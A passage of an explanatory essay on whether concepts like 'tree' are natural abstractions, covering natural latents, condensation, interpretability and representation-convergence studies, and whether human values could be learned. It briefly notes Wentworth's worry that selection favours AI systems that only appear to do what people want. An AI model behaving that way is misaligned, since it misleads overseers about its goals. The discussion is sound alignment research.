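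Mediation is also a problem, because two oaks in the same valley share more than their species. A dry summer leaves a narrow ring in both trunks, so the trees aren't independent even when the species is known. A natural latent between them would have to include the valley's weather as well.

"Tree" is a harder case than "oak" or "dog". We can learn from any one oak, pine or palm that trees have a tall, stiff stem that carries water, but not that most trees make wood, because palms don't. And if the first tree we meet in a forest is a pine, the second is more likely to be a pine too, even when we know everything about trees in general. So "tree" is redundant to some extent but mediates badly. One commenter had a related doubt about chairs, which vary widely in form and have in common mainly that one person can sit on them. Trees do better than chairs because their common function requires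 certain physical features.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Two observations need not have a natural latent. They have an exact one only if they always agree on some feature and are independent given that feature. If there were even a tiny chance that an oak in the plantation had needles, the leaves would no longer be certain to match, and the species would be only an approximate natural latent.

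An approximate natural latent can still be very good if there are enough features. Suppose the leaves match the species in 90% of specimens. One specimen then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species, so the theorem guarantees translation to within 0.94 bits. That guarantee is almost worthless, since there was only one bit to translate. If a specimen has ten independent features that are each 90% reliable, the uncertainty falls to about 0.003 bits, and translation is guaranteed to within about 0.005 bits. This is another reason to expect different minds to agree more about species than about trees, because a species has many more characteristic features.

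The guarantee of translation also assumes that both minds make the same predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions aren't always enough. The paper's example is a communication channel, but the same problem can arise with aspens. Two botanists might each predict whether two groves match on a million bits of genetic detail that vary from one aspen seedling to another. One is almost certain that the groves are a single clone, so all million bits will match. The other is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but the first botanist's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

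Constructing the latents differently partly repairs this. The botanists would still disagree about which value the latent has, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the groves. In a general version of the repair, the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows. One commenter didn't think the example needed repairing, because people with such different beliefs about the groves ought to describe them differently. That seems right about the botanists, but it means the theorem can't guarantee translation between minds that disagree about important facts.

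The result depends even more on how Alice and Bob agree to divide the forest into parts. If they divide it into cells, neighbouring cells share the genotype of an individual tree. If they divide it into individual oaks, the oaks share a species. If they divide it into hectares, the hectares share a climate and a mixture of species. Each division leads to a different latent, and someone who divides the forest into individual trees already has the concept that the theorem was supposed to explain.

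Nate Soares raised a similar worry about windows. He thought it might be circular to define the concept as what we can learn about one window from all the others, because we would first have to know which things are windows. A reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* compares this with clustering. To find a cluster of trees, a learner needs to know which plants belong to it, and to decide which plants belong, she needs to know what the cluster is like. But usually only a few solutions meet both requirements. This answers the charge of circularity well, though the reply concedes that somebody still has to choose which features of the plants to compare.

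Finally, Bob may never use the concept that Alice can find in his model. If his latent is a complete record of one stand of oaks, it determines the species, but nothing in his thinking has to represent the species separately. The same is true of the model that followed every particle. Wentworth pointed out in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt everything it observes and decrypt its answers at the end. It would perform just as well, but nobody looking at the intermediate steps would find a concept of a tree.

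Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real minds will often use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a mind with limited room for information has reason to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that can't rely on any single observation has reason to track it. The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, so researchers have to test it by examining trained networks.

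### Senses and aims

Martín Soto suggested to Wentworth that natural abstractions depend on what someone cares about. People find pressure a useful summary of a gas because they care about large-scale patterns, but someone might care only about the position of one particle. Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature would be the right summary for this person too. Because the gas is chaotic, other measurements wouldn't improve her prediction of where the particle would be much later unless they were extremely precise.

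Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where a particular particle is, so tracking the pressure wouldn't help. Wentworth replied that people don't choose which large-scale quantities they track. He said the precision of their observations limits what they can distinguish, and they can only choose whether to throw away even more information. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses and possibly goals, and Wentworth agreed.

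The whitebark pine shows how this might matter for trees. It grows upright in mild places and as a sprawling shrub high in the mountains, a form called krummholz that other species can also take. Someone who can see only the outlines of plants would group the sprawling pines with other shrubs and the upright ones with other trees. Someone who also examines cones and genes needs the concept of the species to explain what the sprawling and upright pines have in common. In an online argument about this case, one side held that the species isn't a useful abstraction for people who can't observe plants so closely, and the other that their inattention doesn't make the species any less natural.

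Wentworth answered Soto that some goals reward a more general kind of intelligence. He gave the example of a game in which the players don't learn how to win until late in the game. They do best to gather information and build tools that would be useful whatever the goal turned out to be. A mind with this kind of intelligence learns many abstractions and can pick up new ones when it needs them. It can also extend its senses, as people did when they built cameras that detect heat. Wentworth therefore thought people could understand almost any natural abstraction once they paid attention to it. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument for how far different observers would converge.

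This is a weaker claim than the one Wentworth made in *Alignment By Default*. An intelligent creature that lived underground and sensed only chemicals might have a concept for Pando's root system and none for trunks. If Wentworth is right, it could learn our concept of a tree, but it might have no reason to until it met us. This is compatible with the sceptic's conclusion that another mind need not have the concept.

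### Is there a concept right next to "tree"?

One defender of natural abstractions has argued that if two minds both have a concept of trees, their concepts are unlikely to differ slightly. On this view, a mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but no other natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to it.

A critic disagreed, and thought that concepts should vary gradually with a mind's values, methods, experience and senses. The critic compared this to a computer reproducing a photograph of a dog with only 100 colours, chosen to keep the errors as small as possible. The colours it chooses will change slightly if we measure the errors differently, use a cruder method, or photograph the same dog from another angle.

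The defender replied that such slight differences are harmless, and described a graph with six clumps of points. One method might find all six, another might find two groups (top and bottom) or three (left to right), and a very poor one might find only one. Methods that find six clumps will disagree slightly about their centres, but there is no continuous series of answers between six clumps and one.

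Both analogies seem to fit trees in part. In the two-curve example, changing the assumed spread of tree heights moved the boundary, and a smaller change would have moved it less. So minds can differ by any amount about where to draw the boundary. But the number of groups can't change gradually. If trees were short enough for the two humps in the graph of heights to merge, a learner who relied on the humps would go from two categories to one. How well the defender's analogy works depends on whether plants form separate clumps, and a photograph with smoothly changing colours may have no separate clumps.

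### Soares's criticism

Soares shares Wentworth's hope and explains it using the example of a box of gas. Someone who wants to predict the velocity of particle number 57 a long time from now can improve her predictions until she knows the average energy of the gas. After that, she can improve them only by simulating the gas almost perfectly. A mind far more intelligent than ours would face the same limit, so it would need energy, or something equivalent, as a concept. He hopes that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be less tidy examples of such concepts.

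Soares was disappointed by the mathematics Wentworth had produced at the time. He found that one of the main theorems, about information that survives over long distances, applied only to infinitely many variables. He also found an example in which the result for the infinite case was not the limit of the results for larger and larger finite cases. Since there are only finitely many windows, he objected, the theorem didn't apply to them. Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

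The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it needs only two observations and bounds the errors explicitly. But another of Soares's objections still applies. He suspected that a definition of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would also include a huge number of other things, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it notices. The different ways of dividing up a forest support this suspicion, since each produces its own latent and nothing in the theorem makes one preferable to the others.

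### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows for many overlapping concepts from the start. Abram Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation* (2025), by imagining an information desk. A visitor arrives with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a label that matches any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as few pages as possible.

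Suppose it takes 100 pages each to answer questions about oaks, pines and palms. Twenty of those pages are the same for all three, and another 30 are the same for oaks and pines. We could put everything in one notebook of 230 pages, or write three separate notebooks and repeat the common material. We could also write five notebooks: one for all trees, one for oaks and pines together, and one each for what is specific to oaks, pines and palms.

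| Visitor asks about | One notebook | Three notebooks | Five notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| oaks | 230 pages | 100 pages | 100 pages |
| oaks and pines | 230 pages | 200 pages | 150 pages |
| oaks and palms | 230 pages | 200 pages | 180 pages |
| all three | 230 pages | 300 pages | 230 pages |

The five notebooks are at least as good as the alternatives for every visitor. Ordinary data compression minimizes only the total size, so the single notebook would be enough. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski describes the advantage of condensation as local relevance, meaning that someone can answer a typical question by looking at a small part of the information.

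In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the number of pages in each is its entropy. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations for the same questions must approximately correspond. The correspondence applies to each notebook combined with the broader ones above it, so it would match one mind's combined material on oaks and on trees in general with another's.

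*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. A natural latent is like a library with one notebook shared by all observations and a separate one for each. Condensation also allows notebooks shared by smaller groups of observations, which suits trees better, because oaks and pines have more in common with each other than either has with palms.

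Condensation has some of the same limits. Gillen and Chiang say that a perfect condensation is possible only if we can recover everything in a shared notebook from any single thing it covers. The median height of oaks would fail this test, as it did before. Demski adds that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and that its assumptions about how the clerk fetches notebooks are hard to justify except by their results. According to *Research Directions in Condensation*, current work includes the study of condensations that are almost perfect.

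Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, while he expects only that minds will have a good deal in common. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it too specifies conditions under which there is one correct set of latent variables. But those conditions include a list of questions, which Demski thinks of as whatever the mind wants to know. A Samal boatbuilder who asks which plants provide firewood, planks and canoes would have little use for a notebook shared by hardwoods and coconut palms, but an ecologist who asks how plants compete for light would want one. Eisenstat's theorem doesn't imply that their notebooks will match, because they are answering different questions.

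## Concepts in trained models compared with each other and with people's

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined networks that had learned to generate realistic pictures of church exteriors, often with trees around them. Nobody had taught the networks what a tree was, yet switching off a few parts of a network could remove the trees from a picture and leave the church in place. Wentworth later relied on findings of this kind to argue that "tree" is a natural abstraction.

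### Tree units in an image generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained together. The generator turns a random list of numbers into a picture, and the other network learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. The generator gradually changes so that its pictures become harder to detect. The photographs have no labels for the objects in them. The generator builds a picture in a series of layers, and the fourth layer of the church network had 512 units. Each unit produces a grid of 64 numbers, a coarse map of the picture.

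Bau and colleagues looked for units connected with trees by comparing each unit's map with a map of the trees in the finished picture. The second map came from a separate program that had learned to recognise objects from scenes people had labelled. The score was the area where the two maps overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, the trees cover 120, and 80 pixels are in both, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. Real units often scored much lower. A unit in another network that matched dining tables scored 0.34, and a score just above 0.05 could count as a match.

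They then tested whether the units made the trees appear. When they set the chosen units to zero and let the network finish the picture, the trees shrank or vanished. When they forced the units on in other places, trees that suited the surroundings appeared there. A follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured the effect over 10,000 pictures. Switching off the 20 units most specific to trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, leaving fewer and smaller trees. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the network drew walls and windows in its place, so it had apparently computed more of the building than the original picture showed.

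The follow-up also found a tree unit in a network trained for a different task, sorting photographs into 365 kinds of scene. This network learned from the names of scenes, such as "ski resort", but not from the names of objects. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these units, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

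These results support Wentworth's claim that a network can form something like a concept of trees without being given the word, but it is less clear which concept it forms. Most trees in photographs of churches are leafy, so a unit that detects foliage would score almost as well as one that detects trees. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to test the unit on a clipped hedge and a bare oak. The concept also seems to be spread over many units, since removing 20 of them left so much of it intact.

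### Features from sparse autoencoders

Later researchers mostly stopped expecting each concept to have its own unit, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They look instead for patterns of activity across many units, and a common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few items from a long list:

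internal state ≈ *c*₁ × (feature 1) + *c*₂ × (feature 2) + …, with most of the *c*'s equal to zero.

An autoencoder might describe the state that a photograph of an oak in a churchyard produces in a model as the sum of a "tree" feature, a "stone wall" feature and a few others. In one test in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026), the autoencoder had a list of 16,384 features and could use 128 of them at a time.

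Two papers from 2025 suggest that we can't settle whether a network has a concept of trees by looking for one on an autoencoder's list of features, because different autoencoders produce different lists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders pick up features that smaller ones miss, and that a feature can often be split further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data and changed only the random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them.

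One autoencoder might therefore have a single feature for trees, while another trained on the same network has separate features for conifers, palms and broad-leaved trees. Which list of features to use is partly up to the researcher, as with Dennett's two people who bet on different patterns in the same data, but each list has to reproduce the network's internal states reasonably well.

Bangachev and colleagues nonetheless found that different models often look more alike when compared using these lists than when compared using their original internal states. They described each item by the features it used, then checked whether the same items came out as similar in each model. Their finding is compatible with the 2025 results, because two lists can divide things differently and still both give an oak more in common with a pine than with a bicycle.

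They also found that language models agree more closely about common words than rare ones. Their results suggest that the random error in a model's representation of a word shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. Models might then agree better about "tree" than about "hornbeam". Natural latents gave a reason to expect the opposite, since members of a species have more in common than trees in general do. When a learner has limited data, how often a category comes up may matter as much as how much its members have in common.

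### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. The hypothesis compares photographs and sentences to the shadows, and holds that better models recover more of the reality behind them.

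They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that do more have fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find a good representation if there is one. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further. These reasons are less exact than the theorem on translation between natural latents, but they lead to the testable prediction that more capable models should resemble one another more.

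Testing it requires a way to compare, say, a vision model with a language model. Their internal states are lists of numbers that differ in length and have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared relations between items instead. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model's space and counted how many were the same. If a picture of an oak and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, the score for that item is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on average.

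Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), are global. CKA uses the similarity of every pair of items, including many pairs that are far apart. For 1,024 items, there are 523,776 pairs. Two models could both represent the oak as close to the pine but differ in how similar they represent a bicycle and a cathedral as being.

### Re-testing the hypothesis

Larger models can score higher on such measures even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. One is width, the number of values in each internal state. When there are many values and few items, unrelated models get a positive CKA score by chance, and some of the models had eight times as many values as there were items. The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers try every pair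 and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they knew what score to expect from chance. They set the new zero at the level that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. If that level is 0.20 and the real score is 0.30, the corrected score is

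(0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and asked how closely each measure followed the ability of the language model.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

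The global trend mostly disappeared, while the local one remained. In a further test, models matched on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis. They present it as a weaker version of the original, since models that matched on the whole arrangement would also match on neighbours.

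*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on how similar or far apart they were. A fair test needed a global measure that ignored distance, so the paper used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that joins all the items. For 1,024 items this network has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models share.

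With the same 204 pairs and the same kind of correction, all the pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and better models generally shared more. The two scores also rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then required the models to agree about the length of each shared link as well. They gave a link full weight if its lengths in the two models matched and less if they didn't, with a setting τ that controls how strict the comparison is:

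weight = e^(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| / τ).

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Local score that remains | Global score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As the comparison became stricter, the advantage of better models shrank at both scales. This is more informative than the fall in scores, which was bound to happen. In this study, whether the measure took account of distance mattered more than whether it was local or global. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

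The global measure used by You and colleagues may be less global than it sounds. The shortest network connecting all the items always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and with 1,024 items these make up at least 512 of the 1,023 links. Two models that agree about nearest neighbours will therefore share much of the network, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. They acknowledge that the measure captures only one kind of global structure.

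### The same neighbours with a different boundary

The row of plants from 20 m to 20 cm shows why agreement about neighbours may not be enough. Given the typical heights from the two-curve example, a learner who compares heights in metres puts the boundary at 6.75 m, while one who compares the logarithms of the heights puts it at 4.24 m. They disagree about every plant between those two heights, such as one 5 m tall.

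Yet nearly all the plants have the same ten nearest neighbours for both learners, because the plants stand in the same order and only a centimetre apart. The shortest network connecting the plants is also the same, since it runs along the row. Both measures that survived correction would therefore give these learners an almost perfect score. Two trained networks could also agree about which plants are most alike and still disagree about which ones are trees.

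This disagreement is mild compared with the sceptic's question of whether another mind would have the concept at all. But shared neighbours wouldn't guarantee that another mind had the concept either, because a learner could place every plant correctly in the row without dividing the row into shrubs and trees.

### What a shared structure represents

Philosophers have raised a more basic doubt about similarity scores. Suppose a unit in a network becomes active when a picture contains a tree, and also when it contains a telegraph pole in fog. We might say that the unit represents trees and sometimes makes mistakes, or equally that it represents trees-or-poles-in-fog and is always right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that the Platonic representation hypothesis does not solve this problem, because two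 networks could have the same structure under either description. This resembles Putnam's shuffle, in which the relations between words stayed the same while their referents changed.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in how a system uses its internal states. In one family of theories, which Millikan helped develop, a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of tracking. Networks didn't evolve, but Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also give states functions if it stabilises those that lead to success. If the unit helps the network only when a tree is present, it represents trees, and its response to the pole is a mistake.

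Bau and colleagues changed the tree units and observed the effect on the picture, which showed them something about how the rest of the network uses those units. Similarity scores don't provide this kind of evidence. Changing the units is the right kind of test, though it may still not distinguish trees from foliage.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share a structure, but deny that it reveals the fundamental structure of reality. They point out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy almost the same position among other words, close to those for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. In their view, people tend to mention together the things they experience together, so language and photographs share a structure because both reflect the world as people experience it.

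Someone who thinks "tree" names a real pattern can agree, since nobody in this debate claims that trees are fundamental. But if the structure that models share comes from human experience, their agreement is little evidence about a mind without that experience.

### Comparing models with people

To study people's concepts without asking for definitions, psychologists can show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Given an oak, a palm and a bicycle, most people would presumably choose the bicycle. The largest collection of such judgments covers 1,854 everyday objects. Martin Hebart and colleagues gathered its 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people online, according to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). The 1,854 objects form over a billion possible sets of three, so the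 researchers fitted a model that gives each object a position in a space and predicts the remaining choices from those positions.

People don't always agree on this task. In a 2020 study, Hebart and colleagues estimated that even the best possible prediction would match a person's choice only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that predicted 64% of choices would therefore be close to the limit. The fitted space averages over thousands of people whose concepts differ, so a model could match it closely without matching any one person.

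Du and colleagues used the same task and the same 1,854 objects to compare people with ChatGPT-3.5, which received text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also received pictures. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Du and colleagues described each system's judgments using 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as whether something is related to animals or has a fine-grained pattern. The models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one, and also with activity in human brain areas that respond to particular kinds of object. Both models are now several generations old.

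Studdiford and colleagues tested many more models on fewer objects. They chose 128 concepts, including "lion", "banjo" and "car", and asked 77 openly available models questions such as whether a banjo is more similar to a lion or to a car. Each model answered 35,000 such questions. They built a space from each model's answers, then rotated, resized and shifted it to fit the human space as closely as possible. The score was the share of the variation in the human space that the model's space accounted for.

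Models fine-tuned to follow instructions matched people better, and this was the best single predictor of the score. Larger models also did better (a correlation of 0.45 with size), but size made no clear difference after controlling for other features of the models. Training on images as well as text didn't help, though there were few models of that kind. The effect of fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to answer questions will give more consistent answers, which may raise its score even if its concepts stay the same.

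A later revision added GPT-5.4 to get a rough idea of the best score a highly capable model could reach. Some open models scored higher, although they did much worse on standard tests of reasoning. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily have concepts more like people's, which counts against the view that all good models will converge on human concepts.

The match was also closer for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and closer for typical members of a category than for unusual ones. Trees aren't one of these four groups, but if they follow the same pattern, we would expect models to match people better on oaks than on palms, and perhaps less well on either than on chairs.

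In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) separately tested two things that such scores combine: whether language models group items as people do, and whether they treat the same items as typical. They used over 1,000 items in 34 categories from classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance, but an item's closeness to its category's name in a model was only weakly related to how typical people thought the item was. A model might put robins and penguins together as birds without treating the robin as a better example.

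Wentworth expected minds to agree about the centre of a cluster and to differ about doubtful cases at its edge. The groupings that Shani and colleagues tested reveal little about edges, because telling birds from furniture isn't a doubtful case. The weak result for typicality is a more serious problem for him, unless closeness to a word such as "bird" is a poor guide to where the centre of the category lies. People's typicality ratings may also depend on how familiar an item is. For trees, it would help to measure whether a model's representation of an average tree is more like an oak than a palm, without using the word "tree".

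### Inherited categories

Every language model in these comparisons learned from human writing. English writers use "tree" for oaks, pines and palms, so a model that predicts their sentences has to learn that usage, whether or not the category would be natural for anyone else. Studdiford and colleagues also tested fastText, a much smaller system that gives each word a fixed position based on the words that occur near it, and it matched people notably well. The patterns of words people use together may therefore already contain much of what makes a model's concepts look human.

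Vision models vary more, since some learn from labels or captions that people wrote and others learn from pictures alone. Ramidi and Scharp cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which vision models trained without labels aligned better with word positions than those trained on labels did. The opposite would be expected if labels were the main source of agreement. The 204 pairs in the 2026 re-tests included two families of vision models trained without labels, and You and colleagues found that every pair agreed more than chance would explain.

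This is good evidence that labels aren't responsible for all the agreement. Human influence remains, because people chose what to photograph, including the buildings in the church generator's more than one million pictures. Photographers also usually point the camera at a whole object and keep it near the middle of the frame, which may make it easier for a network to learn the objects that people already recognise.

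Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Cichy and colleagues, who recorded brain activity in people and macaques looking at pictures of the same 92 objects. Objects that produced similar activity in one species tended to do so in the other. Macaques have no words, so they can't have got these similarities from language. But the match could come partly from their having eyes and brains much like ours, or from people again having chosen the pictures.

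Words from other cultures could provide a more direct test. A language model trained only on Samal conversations would presumably learn *kayu*, a category that depends on useful wood and leaves out most palms. A vision model trained on unlabelled pictures of the same plants would have no direct information about firewood. If it grouped coconut palms with hardwoods, its grouping would be closer to the English category than to the Samal one, even though it had been given no English words. The pictures could come from cameras pointed in random directions, to reduce the influence of photographers as well.

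### Concepts that people overlook

Researchers may notice a network's concept only if they have it themselves. The program that Bau and colleagues used in 2018 could recognise 336 classes of object, and the 2020 version of their method compared each unit with 1,825 concepts. Both lists included trees. A unit that responded to a pattern with no name would go unlabelled or get the name of the closest thing on the list.

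They checked this for one network, which generated pictures of living rooms. For each of its 512 units, between five and nine people looked at the parts of pictures where the unit was most active and described them in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. For the other 311, or 61%, no word appeared in half of the descriptions. Some of the program's results were also odd. It gave the label "ceiling" to a unit that people had called "sofa", and it had no label for a unit that responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures.

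Some of the 311 units may contribute to familiar concepts that are spread over many units, and others may do very little. But some could represent categories that people don't use. Reporting only the tree, sofa and window units will make the network's concepts seem more human than they are.

Bau and colleagues found one reason to think that the overlooked units matter less. In their scene-recognition network, the units that were important for many kinds of scene also tended to match human concepts best. However, they judged a unit's importance by how much it helped to recognise kinds of scene that people had chosen, such as ski resorts and bedrooms, so a unit that was vital for some other purpose would have looked unimportant.

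Measures based on neighbours or on the odd one out partly avoid this problem, because nobody has to name what a network has learned. But somebody still has to choose the items. The 1,854 objects all have ordinary English names, and people who choose examples for an experiment usually pick clear ones. Since Studdiford and colleagues found that models match people better on typical items, a test of mostly typical items probably overstates the agreement.

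A more revealing test would use plants that people classify differently, such as coconut palms, whitebark pines that sprawl like shrubs, and the crooked *bangkaw* mangroves that the Samal call *kayu*. If networks trained on different unlabelled pictures all grouped these plants in the same way, that would be better evidence of a natural category than matching results for oaks. If the results varied with the pictures or the design of the network, the networks might still match on oaks and pines but differ on how far the category extends.

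## Human values: whether the reasoning about trees carries over

Wentworth and Steiner argued about trees because they wanted to know whether a machine could learn human values. This question belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. If two networks classified oaks the same way and mangroves differently, the mismatch would do little harm, but a similar mismatch about values might do a great deal.

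### From branching patterns to values

*Alignment By Default* starts with human values and uses trees as a comparison. Like the physical model of a forest, a physical model of a group of people would contain their values without marking where in the model those values are. To give an AI system the goal of satisfying them, someone would first have to find them in the model, which Wentworth thinks is the hard part.

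Wentworth argues that human values may have a simple encoding even if they are a jumble of rules of thumb that helped our ancestors reproduce. His reason is that evolution also produced trees, which are just as messy inside, and networks encode them simply. He admits that trees are objects while values are properties of humans, so he compares values to a tree's branching pattern. If a network's concept of a tree has a part that represents branching, its concept of a human might have a part that represents values.

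He thought it about 70% likely that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple encoding of human values. He later commented that this figure was for a weaker claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and raised his estimate for that claim to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves, mainly because they can vary so much between cultures. The difference matters because a network could have excellent concepts of freedom and friendship without any simple record of how people weigh one against the other.

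The next step is to make a system act on the encoding. Wentworth imagines training a second system, with access to the first, on examples of what people want. These examples are only a proxy for what people value, because they record what people said or did. He hopes the easiest way for the second system to fit the examples will be to use the concept of values the first has already learned. For this to work, the examples must be good enough to pick out that concept, but too noisy for the second system to learn how people produced them.

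Suppose a surveyor labels plants for a learner. She calls every tall clipped hedge a tree, and she also mislabels 5% of plants at random. The learner could use the concept "tree" or the concept "what the surveyor calls a tree", which differ only over hedges. Each hedge she labels a tree multiplies the odds of the second concept by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so three such labels multiply them by nearly 7,000. If she made random mistakes 40% of the time, three hedges would multiply the odds by only about 3.4, but the learner would need many more labels to discover that she had trees in mind. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of noise that avoids both problems.

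One critic thought that a system good at prediction would have several concepts of what different groups say about values, and that one of these would probably fit the examples better than the values themselves. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of success if the first step succeeds. Multiplying by the 70% chance of the first step gives 7–14%, which agrees with his estimate of about 10% for the whole path. He put the chance at perhaps half that in the long run, when AI systems would be designing their successors. He thought the most likely cause of failure was that people would keep whichever systems appeared to work, which favours systems that only appear to do what people want.

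### Is there one pattern to find?

Steiner doubted that there was a single pattern of values to point to. His point about logs applies here too, since someone who gives different answers about what she wants may have no single set of values behind them. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he later argued that inferring anyone's values depends on choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when her statements conflict. If he is right, different reasonable choices will give different values, and none of these has to be the true set.

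Wentworth's rough test for a natural abstraction was whether people can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thought human values obviously passed. But people can easily understand an idea even if nothing corresponds to it. A commenter pointed out that people readily grasp the idea of a voting rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, although Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet them all.

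Wentworth's main reply to Steiner was that people often revise their view of what they value as they learn more, and that the target is whatever these revisions move towards. He connected this with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. On this view, someone who makes conflicting statements about their values needn't have two sets of values, just as a botanist who changes her mind about whether a plant is a tree needn't have two concepts of a tree.

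A botanist can check her revisions against trees, but it is less clear what a person can check her values against. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, which Wentworth has since recommended as an account of his view, proposes that the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about values. It compares values to Harry Potter, a character readers can have beliefs about and learn more about, even though they see him only in books and films and he does not physically exist. This comparison differs greatly from the one with trees, which exist whether or not anyone is looking.

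*Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) says we don't know whether human values are "A Thing at all". It roughly equates them with whatever people long for when they imagine it, and distinguishes them from the goodness that parents and teachers describe. One commenter objected that he counts helping sick friends among his values, although the thought of doing their shopping only annoys him. A system that learned what people long for and one that learned which principles they endorse would treat the shopping differently. The word "values" seems to cover two overlapping patterns, much as "tree" covers Steiner's two concepts.

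Another commenter asked what happens when people can modify their own minds. Wentworth answered that heroin already lets people overwrite their values, and that people generally want to avoid this, judging by their current values. So not every change in someone's values is a step towards the target. With trees, we can call a revision an improvement if it leads to better predictions about trees. That test doesn't work as well for values, because an addict may predict her own desires perfectly.

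Wentworth also limited his reply to one person's values at a time. Different people might end up with different values after revising them. Joe Carlsmith, whose essay prompted the discussion in which Steiner made his later argument, calls robust convergence a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

### Maximising the number of trees

In the example with two height curves, the best cut-off misclassified only about 2% of plants. That figure depends on plants turning up in their usual proportions. A system that searches for the best way to reach a goal can change those proportions and may produce a great many cases that were rare before.

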